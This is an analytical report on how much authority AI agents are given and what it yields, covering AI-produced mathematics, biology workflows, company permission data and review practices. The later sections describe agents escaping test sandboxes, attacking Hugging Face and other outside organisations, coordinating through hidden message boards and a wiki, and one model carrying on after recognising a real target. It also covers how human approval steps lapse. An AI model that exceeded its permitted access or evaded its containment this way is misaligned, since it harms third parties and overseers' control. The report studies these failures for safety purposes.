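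An earlier benchmark, OEIS Open, provides a little evidence on tools. Agents given the paper archive or the more elaborate agent software did no better than a basic agent with minimal tools. But no version of either test gave agents internet access or let them pay for help, so the results don't show how much the sealed container limited the agents.

A stronger model seems to have mattered more than wider permissions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of these were in a single release by OpenAI that month, which came from a more capable model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the average cost per result at between $100 and $1,000, which is similar to Epoch AI's budget. The comparison isn't controlled, because OpenAI didn't follow Epoch AI's procedure.

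People chose the problems and made sure that the Lean statements matched what Erdős meant. They also have to extract the ideas from the proofs. Bloom found Astra's disproof of conjecture 1 more natural after he reworked it using lattices (regular grids of points). Adamczewski and Bloom warn that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and their benchmark doesn't test that.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

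On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had received about 4,000 problems, so the published full solutions cover about 6% of them. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the manuscripts it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

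The model apparently needed very little authority. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average computing use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but doesn't list the agent's tools. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results.

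The hardest problems used more resources. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions to the standard procedure, one of them a result about the Riemann zeta function that people also edited for readability. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. That solution took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17. A spending limit of a few hundred dollars would have prevented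 this work, even though the agents didn't need to change anything outside mathematics.

Authority also includes access to data, which is disputed here. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If unpublished work did contribute, the result would be weaker evidence of what a model can do with only a question and published papers.

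About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. The others depend on human readers to check them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or repairable, but expects some serious errors among those without Lean proofs. At the end of November, Infobae still described more than half as lacking a Lean proof.

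The sign error shows why unchecked results become riskier when they build on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a manuscript that would settle whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, there would be about an 86% chance that all three were right and the conclusion was proved.

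Human checking doesn't scale to a release of 722 manuscripts. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof contest, in which thirty expert referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 referee reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first.

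### What a machine check leaves open

When a proof is written in Lean, software checks the argument, and people only have to check that the statement is the right one. For example, the zeta-function manuscript takes 199 pages to prove that none of the function's nontrivial zeros has a real part above 7/8. (The Riemann hypothesis is that they all have a real part of exactly 1/2.) The Lean statement of the manuscript's result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. To check the result, a reader can read those nine lines and run the checker. Leech and colleagues also link to an outside replication.

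OpenAI's next large result, announced in October, was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, confirmed that the Lean version addressed the right problem and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the members as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. This approval step works even though the reviewers can't follow the proof, because they rely on one exact claim. Reviewers of the plans for the physical world that worry Yudkowsky would have no such claim to rely on.

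Even so, someone has to check that the Lean code matches the written proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge did this for part of the Navier–Stokes proof. They reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the written proof does. One mismatch concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem may therefore be safe to use while the written explanation, which mathematicians hoped to learn from, remains unchecked.

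Lean doesn't check novelty either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. Lean proofs would have confirmed that the solutions were correct without showing that they had already been published. Bloom could correct the claim within days because he knew the field.

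A correct result can do harm even if the system that produced it has no authority. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that one of the problems in a batch OpenAI released in August is relevant to lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods. If a sealed agent proved that a widely used cipher was easy to break, anyone who read the proof could attack computers that rely on the cipher, even though the agent had never accessed an outside computer. The checker would accept this proof as readily as a harmless one, so someone would have to decide whether to publish it.

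### Results that only experts can judge

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

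The agents completed the engineering, so a lack of permissions seems unlikely to have caused the rejections. But two cases are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. If half of all such projects satisfied the experts, two in a row would fail a quarter of the time. The experts, who wrote the original papers, may also have favoured their own approach. But nobody had a quicker test, and someone without their knowledge might have accepted the work because the code ran.

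An AI's share of the credit for a discovery is just as hard to check. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. A group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work, but not how much of the idea came from Claude. If the group's account is right, the case shows what an AI can add to years of human research, but not what it could have discovered alone.

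### Which steps in biology need authority

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He had in mind a virtual biologist that would perform, direct and improve nearly everything biologists do. He thought people underestimated AI's potential in biology because they pictured it as a way to analyse data.

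This is mainly an argument for capability rather than broad authority. Amodei allowed that the virtual biologist could either control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist instructs graduate students. An AI that only told people what to do would still be an adviser, and as long as they followed its advice, it would need an enormous range of skills but almost no permissions.

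The steps of developing a treatment differ in how much authority an AI would need to do them alone and in what else slows them down.

| Step | Authority needed | What limits the pace regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a hypothesis and design a test | Access to data | Gaps in existing data |
| Obtain materials and equipment | A budget | Manufacture and delivery |
| Run the experiment | Control of robots or staff | The growth of cells and animals |
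| Test the treatment on patients | Power to recruit and treat people | The time that benefits and side effects take to appear |
| Bring it into general use | A regulator's approval | The regulator's review and the capacity to manufacture |

Suppose a project takes ten years: three for thinking and design, one for waiting while people approve and arrange experiments, and six for the experiments and trials themselves. An AI adviser that makes the thinking and design ten times as fast saves 2.7 years. Giving the AI authority to arrange the experiments too might save the year of waiting.

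Better ideas could also shorten the experiments. Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and that one that works well can be approved quickly, as the COVID-19 vaccines were. This fits a standard statistical rule that the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. But if regulators want five years of data on side effects, collecting it takes five years no matter who runs the trial.

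If good advice halved the six years of experiments, the project would take 4.3 years if people arranged the experiments and 3.3 years if they didn't have to. The year of waiting would then be 23% of the total, up from 14%. As in the growth models, a limit on authority has a proportionally larger effect once AI has sped up everything else. Whether the effect is that large in biology depends on how long laboratories actually wait for human decisions, which Amodei's essay doesn't estimate.

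### When a check can take the place of trust

The mathematics results suggest that a system needs little authority when people can check its output cheaply. The reason is easier to see with numbers. Let a result be right with probability p, and let it be worth V if it is right and cost L if someone uses it when it is wrong. A check costs c, passes every correct result and catches a share d of the wrong ones. The expected value of checking a result and using it if it passes is then

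pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

The table uses V = 100 and L = 1,000. The other figures are invented too.

| Situation | p | d | c | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system, no check | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −450 |
| Unreliable system, machine check | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Unreliable system, expert review | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | −10 |
| Very reliable system, no check | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

A check that takes little effort and catches every error makes a system useful even if it is wrong half the time. If the check is an expert review that misses one error in ten, the system has to be right more than 55% of the time to be worth using. Without any check, its usefulness depends entirely on how reliable it is. People who want to give AI authority over work that nobody can check well are therefore relying on the claim that it is trustworthy.

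Success on checkable problems only partly supports that claim. In Epoch AI's test, cheating couldn't produce an accepted proof, so even a dishonest agent had to find a real one. Its record there is little evidence of how it would behave where a false result could pass. AlphaFold avoids much of this difficulty because its users treat each prediction as a hypothesis, but they then have to pay for an experiment to test it.

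Checking the output also doesn't cover what an agent does while producing it. An agent could produce a correct proof after breaking into another computer to get more processing power. Epoch AI used the checker to reject false proofs and a container with no network access to limit what the agent could reach.

The best test of the pattern would run the same model on the same biological problem, once with control of a laboratory and once with people carrying out its instructions. If the model did far better with control, even after allowing for the people's delays, easy checking would be a poor substitute for authority. If the results were similar, a very capable adviser could provide most of the benefit Amodei expects.

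## How much authority organisations grant and what they gain

Companies regularly choose between AI that advises and AI that acts, but they seldom try both on the same work and compare the results. Their records show fairly well how much authority they grant. The gains from that authority are harder to measure, because companies tend to change the model, the work and the permissions at the same time.

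### What organisations permit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions that customers' agents took using Claude. Almost half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. About 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so people may have overseen fewer actions than these figures suggest. It also couldn't detect checks that customers made later.

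Most of these actions are therefore easy to undo. But the 0.8% that are irreversible may contribute more than 0.8% of the value. An agent may edit files hundreds of times before one command releases the finished program to customers, and the edits are worth little until somebody gives that command. A count of actions can't show whether the value is spread across all of them or concentrated in the few that are irreversible.

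Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. This suits software, where people can test and reverse changes.

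Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people allow them, which it calls a "deployment overhang", partly because the longest turns lengthened smoothly and didn't jump when a new model came out. This is weak evidence, because the number of users was growing quickly and the longest turns became shorter again after mid-January.

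People have kept most of the decisions about what to do. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Firms that sell software and related services gave AI wide authority over coding and documentation, and some had one model review another's code. People kept control of the architecture, or overall system design, and the firms gave AI little authority inside the finished products.

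Safety-critical organisations were stricter. Some let AI only complete lines of code within components that people had defined. An architect of driver-assistance systems described giving AI little authority over the design of the whole system, more over building components, and a growing amount over reorganising code within a module. His target is one failure per 100 million hours. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years of continuous driving. He told the interviewers that the field doesn't yet have methods for making such a case. His employer therefore limits AI partly because it can't check that the resulting system would meet the target.

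A team that runs a government's digital services gave agents authority over many kinds of task but very little over data. Agents could help write requirements, code, tests and even analyses of legal documents, but the team removed personal data before anything reached the model. The team leader said that there was no real legislation to follow and that his staff had set the rule themselves.

### Why people approve without reading

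An approval step limits authority only if the person reads what they approve. Suppose a developer sees 100 permission requests a day and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly, which takes 25 minutes in total. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer will see one about every 100 working days. On the other days, skipping the reading saves time and does no harm, so it easily becomes a habit.

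According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all requests are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve even more. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of how carefully people check requests. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

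Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic classifier that reviews each action and tries to block any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the total only to just under 90%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automatic check the default for many customers from August 2026. But low stakes don't easily explain why refusals fell over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

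People pay attention to some approvals. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans come up less often, and users know whether a plan matches what they want. Many of these rejections may have nothing to do with danger, but they show that users are making the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, users have real authority over plans but often only formal authority over commands.

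Frequent permission requests can also lead people to grant more authority than they would otherwise choose. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the automatic check because its engineers were tired of requests, which was pushing them towards switching permission checks off.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four relied at least partly on frequent permission requests. When an agent didn't ask, it usually left the decision to an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or adjust. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, though the same action needed permission in the ordinary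 chat.

The settings sometimes restricted the products less than they seemed to. Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, didn't let users withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, so an old session still had that access if somebody reopened it. Users of these products may therefore not know how much authority they have given.

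### What one company gained, and what it stopped checking

The most detailed record of the gains comes from a software company that encouraged its engineers to use AI with no spending limit. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

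The company reached that point in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, allowed for trends across the company, and estimated that adoption multiplied output by about 1.5. Two other methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The median pull request also nearly doubled in size, so the increase didn't come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

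Since the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, so its figures are approximate.

| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
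| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Automatic review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Late in the period, the company also began to let AI approve some changes, so an agent's work could reach the main code without any person agreeing to it. This increased the agents' authority, though no engineer had to change an agent's list of tools.

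If the company had still required human review for 89% of pull requests, the reviews its staff did in April 2026 would have covered about 237 pull requests, not 310. If it had still required written comments on 39%, they would have covered 167. By this rough estimate, total output under the old standard would have grown 1.7 to 2.4 times instead of 3.1 times, unless reviewers had found more time. The limit of 1/a on the speed-up from agents applies only while people keep doing the approval work, and this company stopped doing part of it.

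It is unclear how much safety, if any, the company gave up. The share of changes merged stayed about the same, as did the share that developers later reversed. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss hidden defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would also reveal little about rare disasters. If reviewers were mainly useful for stopping one ruinous change every ten years, ten months of normal results would look the same with or without them.

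### From more code to more value

More pull requests don't necessarily lead to more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Something between writing code and releasing it evidently limited the gain.

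Large companies are adopting agents faster than they are reporting profits from AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A yes-or-no question would miss growing benefits at firms that had already answered yes, as well as gains that competition passes on to customers as lower prices. But if broad authority were already producing very large profits, more firms would probably have noticed.

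Individual projects can go much faster. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust took 11 days with one supervising engineer, who presumably couldn't read so much new code closely in that time. However, a port is unusually easy to check because the old program shows how the new one should behave, and people had already decided what Bun should do. Projects like this show how fast agents can work once those decisions are made and a good test exists, but they are a minority of what software companies do.

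### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies use their own agents heavily. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude directs the work under human supervision. That was up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures how much work Claude directs, not what Claude may do without asking, so a project could count as led by Claude even if a person had to approve every expensive experiment.

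OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, show that its agents still need help. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). Without this help, many of these tasks would have failed. Wider permissions could have replaced the person only where they were just supplying access.

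An earlier set of internal figures looks more favourable to autonomy but doesn't show that autonomy improved results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also released new models during those months, and its staff gained practice. A better model would succeed more often and need less help even if greater independence contributed nothing.

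### Review, demand or permissions

The reasons agents stop give some evidence on whether permissions hold them back. Anthropic sorted 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code by why Claude stopped. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 35% of cases. It stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, because it lacked credentials or access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%.

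About a quarter of these stops concerned authority, and about half concerned what the user wanted or which approach they preferred. As with the request to update John's number, wider permissions would not have settled questions about what the user wanted or preferred. These figures probably understate the effect of permissions, because people don't give an agent jobs it isn't allowed to finish. For example, a company that bars agents from its payment system won't ask them to make payments, so no agent there will stop for lack of access to it.

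Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automatic check produce about 25% more pull requests, which is the closest thing to a measurement of how much permission requests slow work down. If nothing else differed between the customers, the requests took up a fifth of the time spent on each change. That is a noticeable loss, but far from most of the benefit. The comparison isn't clean, because customers chose whether to adopt the check and the most active ones may have been the keenest to do so.

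Review looks like a tighter limit in software. At He and colleagues' company, tools were plentiful but the number of reviewers didn't keep pace. Several of the people Bosch and colleagues interviewed also complained that the work of validating AI's output was growing faster than people could do it. But review wasn't the only limit. He and colleagues found that, within the same company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer collections of code but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Older code may be harder for an agent to understand, a problem that changing the agent's permissions wouldn't fix.

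Even when review is faster, demand still limits the gain, though more for some benefits than others. If customers want only so many new programs, nobody will download the extra releases. The thousandth new note-taking app adds very little, but a hospital system with 1,000 known vulnerabilities can use every correct patch.

The limits also depend on one another. The driver-assistance architect's employer restricts its AI because it can't yet show that the AI's work is safe enough, so a better method of checking would probably lead to wider permissions. At one defence company, however, national law requires a person to be responsible for lethal decisions, and the architect Bosch and colleagues interviewed said that this law was the binding limit, whatever the technology could do. Better checking wouldn't widen permissions there unless it led legislators to change the law.

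### Why trusted systems may only look better

Many of these comparisons are unreliable because people give more authority to systems they trust, and often give those systems easier or safer work. Suppose agents succeed at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, whatever their permissions. If 90% of the tasks a company gives its unrestricted agents are easy, those agents will succeed 91.5% of the time. If only 30% of the restricted agents' tasks are easy, they will succeed 70.5% of the time. The unrestricted agents will look 21 percentage points better, though their authority made no difference. Even if approval steps raised the restricted agents' success rate by five points on every task, those agents would still look worse.

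The same applies to people. He and colleagues found that early adopters of AI were nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they started using it. In Anthropic's June study, each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions ended in verified success about twice as often. The experts probably got more done per prompt because they knew what to ask for, so these results don't show that novices should let Claude do more per prompt.

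*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers another example, from public AI software projects. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI were reviewed by someone other than their author, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it seems to be due more to who used AI than to how projects treated its work. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate dropped below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents left any trace in these projects.

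Trusted agents sometimes get the harder work. In Anthropic's February sample, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of actions on the most complex, perhaps because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. Harder work could make unrestricted agents look worse than they are. The bias may also favour them where they get easier work, and a company can't correct for it without knowing how it assigned the work.

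He and colleagues avoid much of the problem by comparing each developer with their own past. But they estimate the effect of using AI, and the company relaxed its reviews over the same months. To isolate the effect of authority, a company would have to randomly assign similar tasks to agents with different permissions, then follow the results long enough to find hidden defects.

### Whether slow adoption keeps AI under control

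Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect ordinary institutions to limit both the speed and the danger of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that its effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology advances quickly. They also expect controlling AI systems to become a growing part of people's work, since poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be worth using. On this view, businesses will limit AI's authority for their own reasons.

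Safety-critical organisations restrict AI the most, agents are still used mostly in software, and profits have lagged behind adoption. Even the company He and colleagues studied, which had unlimited AI tools and pressure from management, took ten months to double its output per developer. Most of the estimated gain came from accumulated use, and output barely changed when the company announced its target.

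The prediction about control has done less well in software. Within a year or so, the share of changes that had no human review at one company rose from 11% to 32%, and Anthropic stopped asking many of its customers to approve each action. Neither shift took decades of institutional change. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that automatic checks are also control, and they do recommend monitoring and least privilege. In the experiment with dangerous commands, the automatic check did far better than the people. But this kind of control depends on how good the checking software is, so we can no longer assume that AI will stay bounded because people are slow.

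Their argument also works better for benefits than for harms. Growth depends on how widely people use AI, so a few enthusiastic companies can't raise it much, whereas the worst case depends on the most permissive user. If 99 companies in 100 give their agents only narrow permissions, the economy will lose most of what broad authority could add, but the hundredth company's agent can still do as much damage as its access allows.

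## Whether limits on authority held in 2026, and what tightening them cost

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach in practice, and in 2026 that was sometimes far more than its operators intended. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic entered the computers of outside organisations during tests in supposedly closed environments. Both companies later described what they had meant to allow and what the systems did, so these cases are direct evidence on whether narrow authority kept the harm small.

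### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified software weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in isolated virtual computers. They could install software packages from an internal service, but OpenAI had not given them internet access or a way to contact agents working on other tasks.

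The agents obtained both. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

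The agents took passwords and some internal data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, although they had gained the ability to change its private source code. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Their narrow authority had already failed to contain them, so the harm seems to have stayed modest because of their aim. These systems were not passively safe, since agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done much more harm.

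Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about other activity. It had received earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May, and on 27 June its on-call staff investigated an alert about the same test but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

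### Three organisations and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets inside a test network. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

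| Model | What it reached | Harm | What it did on signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of company data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside computers, one of them at a security company | Ran malicious software on all 15 and took the security company's credentials | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
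| Internal research model | One company's online application | Gained unauthorised access | Stopped |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which seems right about the cause, because closing the connection would have prevented all three. That explanation is less reassuring about Opus 4.7, which recognised in every run that the system was real and carried on. An operator who relied on that model to stay within the exercise would have had no effective limit. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped. This would be encouraging if it were a trend, but Anthropic cautions that three different incidents are not a controlled comparison.

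### Limits left open and limits overcome

OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got past a limit that was in place by exploiting weaknesses that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. OpenAI put a rebuilt version of the affected service online early on 6 July, and agents had internet access again less than two days later.

Some of what happened in July was still a design fault. METR found that the agents could exchange messages using only their ordinary permission to install software. A graph of influence like Parisel's might have shown OpenAI that its supposedly isolated agents were connected.

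Layered defences are weaker when agents can communicate. Suppose 20,000 agents face two barriers, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past each one. If the agents work separately, the chance that any of them passes both is about 0.02%. If the first agent past a barrier can show the others how to follow, all 20,000 can try the second, and the chance of a breach rises to about 75%. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, but METR reports that OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents.

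Tasks that agents can't complete can also lead them to exceed their limits. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI similarly found that an agent in training looked for a way around a restriction when it couldn't open the files its task required. Reducing an agent's authority without changing its task can therefore give it a reason to exceed that authority. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken.

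Other cases resulted from poor configuration. In September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also described incidents in tests that outside organisations ran on its models. Irregular had left a connection open by mistake, while the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack. Because the institute had not tried to restrict the agents to a closed network, its incident provides little evidence about whether such a restriction would have worked.

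### How many cases there were

Nobody knows how often agents exceed their authority, because companies publish incidents but seldom count the runs in which nothing happened. In a partial count, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found that six, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. The rate may have been much higher among runs where the connection worked and the model couldn't reach its target as intended. It would presumably be much lower for an agent that processes invoices, since nobody tells it to attack anything.

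The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that by 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records. It called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident it had found, but that could change as the search continues.

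A group of outside researchers called the Nightingale collective reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). The group attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which suggests but doesn't prove that OpenAI ran them. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

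Even the independent investigation of the July attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR and Redwood's team spent six days at the company and read transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the data. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for broader inquiries into whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies address it.

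Nearly all the well-documented cases come from tests or training, where developers remove protections that customers' systems have. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warned in response to the July reports that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The cases show that an agent's reach can exceed its authority, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely this is with the agent it has bought.

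### What tightening the limits cost

The incidents led both companies to stop some of their work.

| Measure | Work stopped or withheld | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use online tools | Some resumed quickly; many runs with the new Astra model were still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
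| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Depends on the intended start date |
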